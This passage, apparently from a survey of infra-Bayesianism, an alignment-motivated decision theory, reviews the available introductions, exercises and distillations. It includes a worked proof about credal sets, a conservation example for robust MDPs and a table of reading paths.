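Readers have also been confused about what is new in infra-Bayesianism. Demski told his readers that researchers in imprecise probability hadn't found a good update rule, and said he had forgotten why one can't just update every distribution in the set. Kosoy supplied the reason and pointed out that Gilboa and Schmeidler already had a rule equivalent to hers.

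The evidence is mixed on whether the difficulty of the posts delayed the discovery of errors. Careful readers checked the 2020 posts, and one objection led the authors to replace the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric with the weak topology. The easier texts also drew detailed corrections. A reader of the exercises noticed that the definition of a vector space lacked a condition. A reader of *Untangling Infrabayesianism* questioned an argument about sets that cannot be given a size, and its author admitted mixing up two proofs. More people can check a text they can follow, but no source shows that clearer posts would have exposed the authors' mistakes sooner.

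In 2022 a reader of the exercises asked whether there were plans to publish in a peer-reviewed journal, since citable work might attract researchers able to contribute. Kosoy's thesis has since appeared in a journal. Uptake among mathematicians outside AI safety is hard to judge. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed Demski's advertisement on to a forum for category theorists, explaining that few people could then access some of the field's advanced frameworks. The nLab entry on the theory is only a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023.

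## Introductions, exercises and distillations

Readers who gave up on the 2020 posts can start elsewhere. The infra-Bayesianism index on LessWrong, the forum that hosts most writing about the theory, lists at least ten attempts to explain it. These range from podcast interviews to a sheet of exercises and differ mainly in how much of the mathematics they leave out.

### Interviews and early explanations

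The easiest introduction is probably Daniel Filan's interview with Kosoy for AXRP in March 2021. It covers the trouble with realizability, hypotheses as convex sets of distributions, and problems involving predictors, and it assumes little more than basic probability. One research newsletter writer said the interview had finally made the 2020 sequence clear enough to summarise. The interview doesn't include proofs, so listeners have to take the theorems on trust.

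*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) goes over the basics again. Kosoy then explains how physicalism is meant to solve naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. Readers who only want the learning theory can stop after the basics.

Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) gives more of the mathematics. He suggests either skimming it in one go or spending two hours to an afternoon on it. He starts with earlier work on agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth, such as logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no bettor can exploit for unlimited gains. He then maps out the 2020 posts and follows one route through them, from the definition of an infradistribution to Newcomb's problem. He considers only histories up to a fixed length so that the number of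 outcomes is finite. He leaves out many of the proofs and says he isn't sure he understands them all. He says little about how an agent learns.

Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) is shorter and covers only realizability and decision theory. One reader wanted more about the framework before the decision rule. They asked whether an agent's set contains every distribution that fits its observations, which would be almost all of them, and whether the agent weights them by how well they fit. Each hypothesis specifies its own set in advance, and the prior puts weights only on the hypotheses.

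*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applies the update rule to one concrete infradistribution and finds that updates can be extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that its earlier observations make unlikely. The calculation is useful because few introductions carry out an update, but a single example can't show how common this sensitivity is.

In April 2023, David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had published a critical review of the theory that February, wrote a short non-technical explanation of it. *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, which came out that August, re-explains the theory in about 12,000 words with much more mathematics.

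### The job, the textbook and the exercises

In March 2022 Demski advertised for someone to communicate the theory. The advertisement is now marked "closed", but it is unclear whether anyone took the job. The exercises and a video series for beginners both came out that September. Brittany Gelb's later introduction began as a commission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, according to the acknowledgements in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. The acknowledgements don't mention the advertisement.

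Appel was also working on a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and grow with the theory. When someone asked for a public version to use in a curriculum, he recommended his exercises instead and described them as the textbook's exercise section. The plan seems to have lapsed, since as of May 2026 LessWrong's index listed neither the textbook nor a second part of the exercises.

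*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* is for people who want to develop their own proofs. Appel thought readers would remember more from solving problems than from "slogging through the old posts". He admitted that the exercises contain little motivation or philosophy and that he hadn't calibrated their difficulty.

The following problem isn't from the sheet, but it calls for the kind of proof that the exercises are meant to teach. Let rewards be any bounded continuous functions, as in the second version of the theory. An infradistribution is then a set H of a-measures (m, b), and h(f) is the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over H. Show that Murphy needs only probability distributions without offsets, so that H represents a credal set, exactly when

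h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c

for every reward f, every number a ≥ 0 and every constant c.

To prove one direction, we assume that Murphy chooses only among probability distributions μ. The expected value of the reward af + c under each μ is a·E_μ[f] + c, so the lowest value is a·h(f) + c.

For the other direction, the solver has only the equation and needs to learn something about the pairs in H. By duality, a pair (m, b) belongs to H exactly when m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every reward f. Take any pair in H, let λ be the total mass of m, and apply this inequality to the reward af + c:

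a·m(f) + λc + b ≥ a·h(f) + c.

This has to hold for every a ≥ 0 and every c, so the solver can choose convenient values.

1. Set a = 0. Then (λ − 1)c + b ≥ 0 for every c. If λ were above 1, a very negative c would break this, and if λ were below 1, a large positive c would. For example, λ = 0.8 and b = 0.1 already fail at c = 1. So λ = 1, and m is a probability distribution.
2. Since λ = 1, the terms with c cancel. Dividing by a positive a leaves m(f) + b/a ≥ h(f). As a grows, b/a tends to 0, so m(f) ≥ h(f) for every f.
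3. By duality, the pair (m, 0) is therefore also in H. Its value is never above that of (m, b), so Murphy doesn't need the offset.

The distributions m with m(f) ≥ h(f) for every f form a closed convex set, which is the credal set.

This proof uses only one theorem, duality. The hard part is noticing that the solver can find the scale by using constant rewards, and that large multiples of a reward make the offset negligible. The solver also has to know which version of the theory applies. If rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, step 1 would fail because c could not exceed 1. In that version, the set for a fair coin contains the pair m = (1/4, 1/4) with b = 1/2, whose scale is only 1/2. The solver would have to work with minimal points instead.

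### The introduction that the authors recommend

Diffractor and Vanessa now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which appeared in five parts between May and December 2025. Its main text is about as long as that of the first three posts of 2020 (79 and 82 minutes, by LessWrong's reading-time estimates). Its proofs are much shorter (24 minutes, compared with 153), partly because Gelb works mostly with credal sets.

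Part one explains why realizability fails and tells the story of Bob, Ingrid and Omega's bets. One reader called it the best explanation they had seen. Part two teaches only ordinary reinforcement learning, up to regret, traps and learnability, so anyone who knows that material can skip it.

Part three replaces environments with credal sets and causal laws, then defines infra-regret and proves the learnability theorem. The reader needs some topology and must use the metric from the proof section instead of the one in the main text. Readers' questions about this part led to a correction to the space of policies and prompted Kosoy to defend averaging regret over laws.

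Part four, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, covers the robust Markov decision processes that appear in the regret bounds, which it calls supra-MDPs. Gelb's example is a population of Sumatran tigers. If conservationists protect it from poachers, it has a 6 per cent chance of dying out each year. If they do nothing, the chance is between 8 and 20 per cent, depending on how well connected the subpopulations are, which is hard to measure and can change. The credal set for doing nothing contains this whole range, and Murphy may pick a different value every year. With protection, the probability that the population survives ten years is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. Without it, the worst-case probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

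The same part shows how an agent can simplify a detailed model. Suppose that in the full model, a population left alone dies out with probability 0.08 if it is well connected and 0.2 if it is fragmented. If the agent merges these two states into one, "alive", its credal set for doing nothing is the range of extinction probabilities from 0.08 to 0.2. A policy that guarantees some reward in the merged model also guarantees it in the full one, as long as rewards don't depend on the dropped distinction. An agent can therefore plan with a model much smaller than its world, which was the original motivation for the theory.

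Gelb also gives the algorithm that works backwards from the last step, but her formula leaves out the loss at the current step, so code that follows it literally will give wrong answers. Suppose protecting the tigers incurs a loss of k this year, their survival is worth 1 next year, and nothing else is at stake. In the worst case, protection is worth 0.94 − k and doing nothing is worth 0.8, so protection is better only if k is below 0.14. Because the printed formula omits k, it ranks protection higher however large k is.

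With an infinite horizon and discounting, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Gelb also treats the process as a game in which Murphy controls the transitions. This is similar to the game-theoretic explanation of the theory for which John Wentworth had offered $500 in March 2023.

Part four ends by explaining that any crisp causal law can be written as a process whose state the agent can't fully see. Murphy picks one of the law's environments at the start, and the hidden state consists of that environment and the history so far. This form is useful for proofs but not for computing, since it usually has infinitely many states.

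A reader pointed out that the part's version of a bandit stores each pull's result in the next state, so the agent incurs the resulting loss one step late. The reply was that the delay doesn't matter because it changes regret bounds only by mild constants.

Part five, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, goes beyond credal sets to sets of contributions, the measures with missing mass that handle Newcomb's problem. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that contains zero and every contribution smaller than one of its members. Gelb describes it as a fuzzy set of distributions, in which a distribution's degree of membership is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which p times the distribution is in the set. For example, in the supracontribution made of (0.4, 0.6) and everything below it, only (0.4, 0.6) has membership 1. A fair coin has membership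 0.8, because 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.4, 0.4) is in the set and any larger multiple isn't.

One reader noticed that contributions correspond to the weighted probability measures that Halpern and a co-author had studied, and asked how the two theories are related. The reply was that Halpern's rule minimises the largest weighted regret, while the infra-Bayesian rule generalises maximin. According to the reply, minimax regret doesn't work well with learning, and its closest counterpart in learning theory, adversarial regret, takes too much data to control in Markov decision processes.

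The same reader remarked that the sequence doesn't discuss updating. This is its largest gap.

### One quantity in three texts

These texts explain lower expectation in different ways. An example that illustrates the difference is the coin whose probability of outcome 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4, with a reward of 0.4 for outcome 0 and 0.6 for outcome 1.

The first technical post of 2020 defines the lower expectation over a set of sa-measures on a compact metric space. This gives 0.45 for the coin, but the reader has to work through the general definitions before calculating it.

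In Shimi's finite version, each a-measure is a list of numbers, and the reader finds the coin's lower expectation by comparing two dot products. The coin's two extreme points are (3/4, 1/4, 0) and (1/4, 3/4, 0). Their dot products with (0.4, 0.6, 1) are 0.45 and 0.55, so the lower expectation is the smaller value, 0.45.

Gelb minimises loss, so the outcomes have losses of 0.6 and 0.4, and the highest expected loss is 0.55, which corresponds to a reward of 0.45. Part three gives the formal definition only for a causal law and a policy, after it covers the topologies on policies and destinies. Part one has already illustrated the idea in dollars, when Ingrid works out the worst case for each of her bets.

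Shimi's version is the easiest to calculate with and prepares readers for offsets. Gelb's prepares them better for the regret bounds, which Kosoy and Appel prove for credal sets.

### What no introduction covers yet

None of these texts explains the proof of a modern regret bound. Gelb's part four only states the two bounds for robust Markov decision processes, and calls the newer one an improvement although it isn't always smaller. Only the research papers explain how IUCB and the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient work. Related teaching material may help with the background. Kosoy published video lectures on her research agenda in October 2024, an online course in learning theory was announced in January 2025, and lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers followed in October 2025.

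No introduction covers updating in Gelb's notation or leads from the definitions to working code. Filan's interview is the easiest introduction to physicalism, and the technical posts are the next step.

As of May 2026, the newest introduction in LessWrong's index was the last part of Gelb's sequence, from December 2025. The index might not include talks or courses held elsewhere.

| Goal | Where to start | What the reader needs | What is missing |
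|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the argument | The 2021 AXRP interview, then part one of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* | Basic probability | Formal definitions and proofs |
| Check a proof about credal sets | Parts two and three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, with their proof sections | Real analysis, some topology and measure theory | Updating and offsets |
| Check a proof about infradistributions | Shimi's finite case, then the 2020 posts | Functional analysis and convex analysis | Current notation |
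| Learn to prove things about infradistributions | *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* | Linear algebra, analysis and patience | Motivation, and any later parts |
| Prove a new regret bound | Part three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, then Kosoy's thesis and her 2025 paper with Appel | Bandit theory and concentration inequalities | A gentle introduction to the proofs |
| Write code | Part four of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, with the current step's loss restored, and the code released in May 2026 | Programming and basic reinforcement learning | Code for problems with several steps, and an implementation of IUCB |
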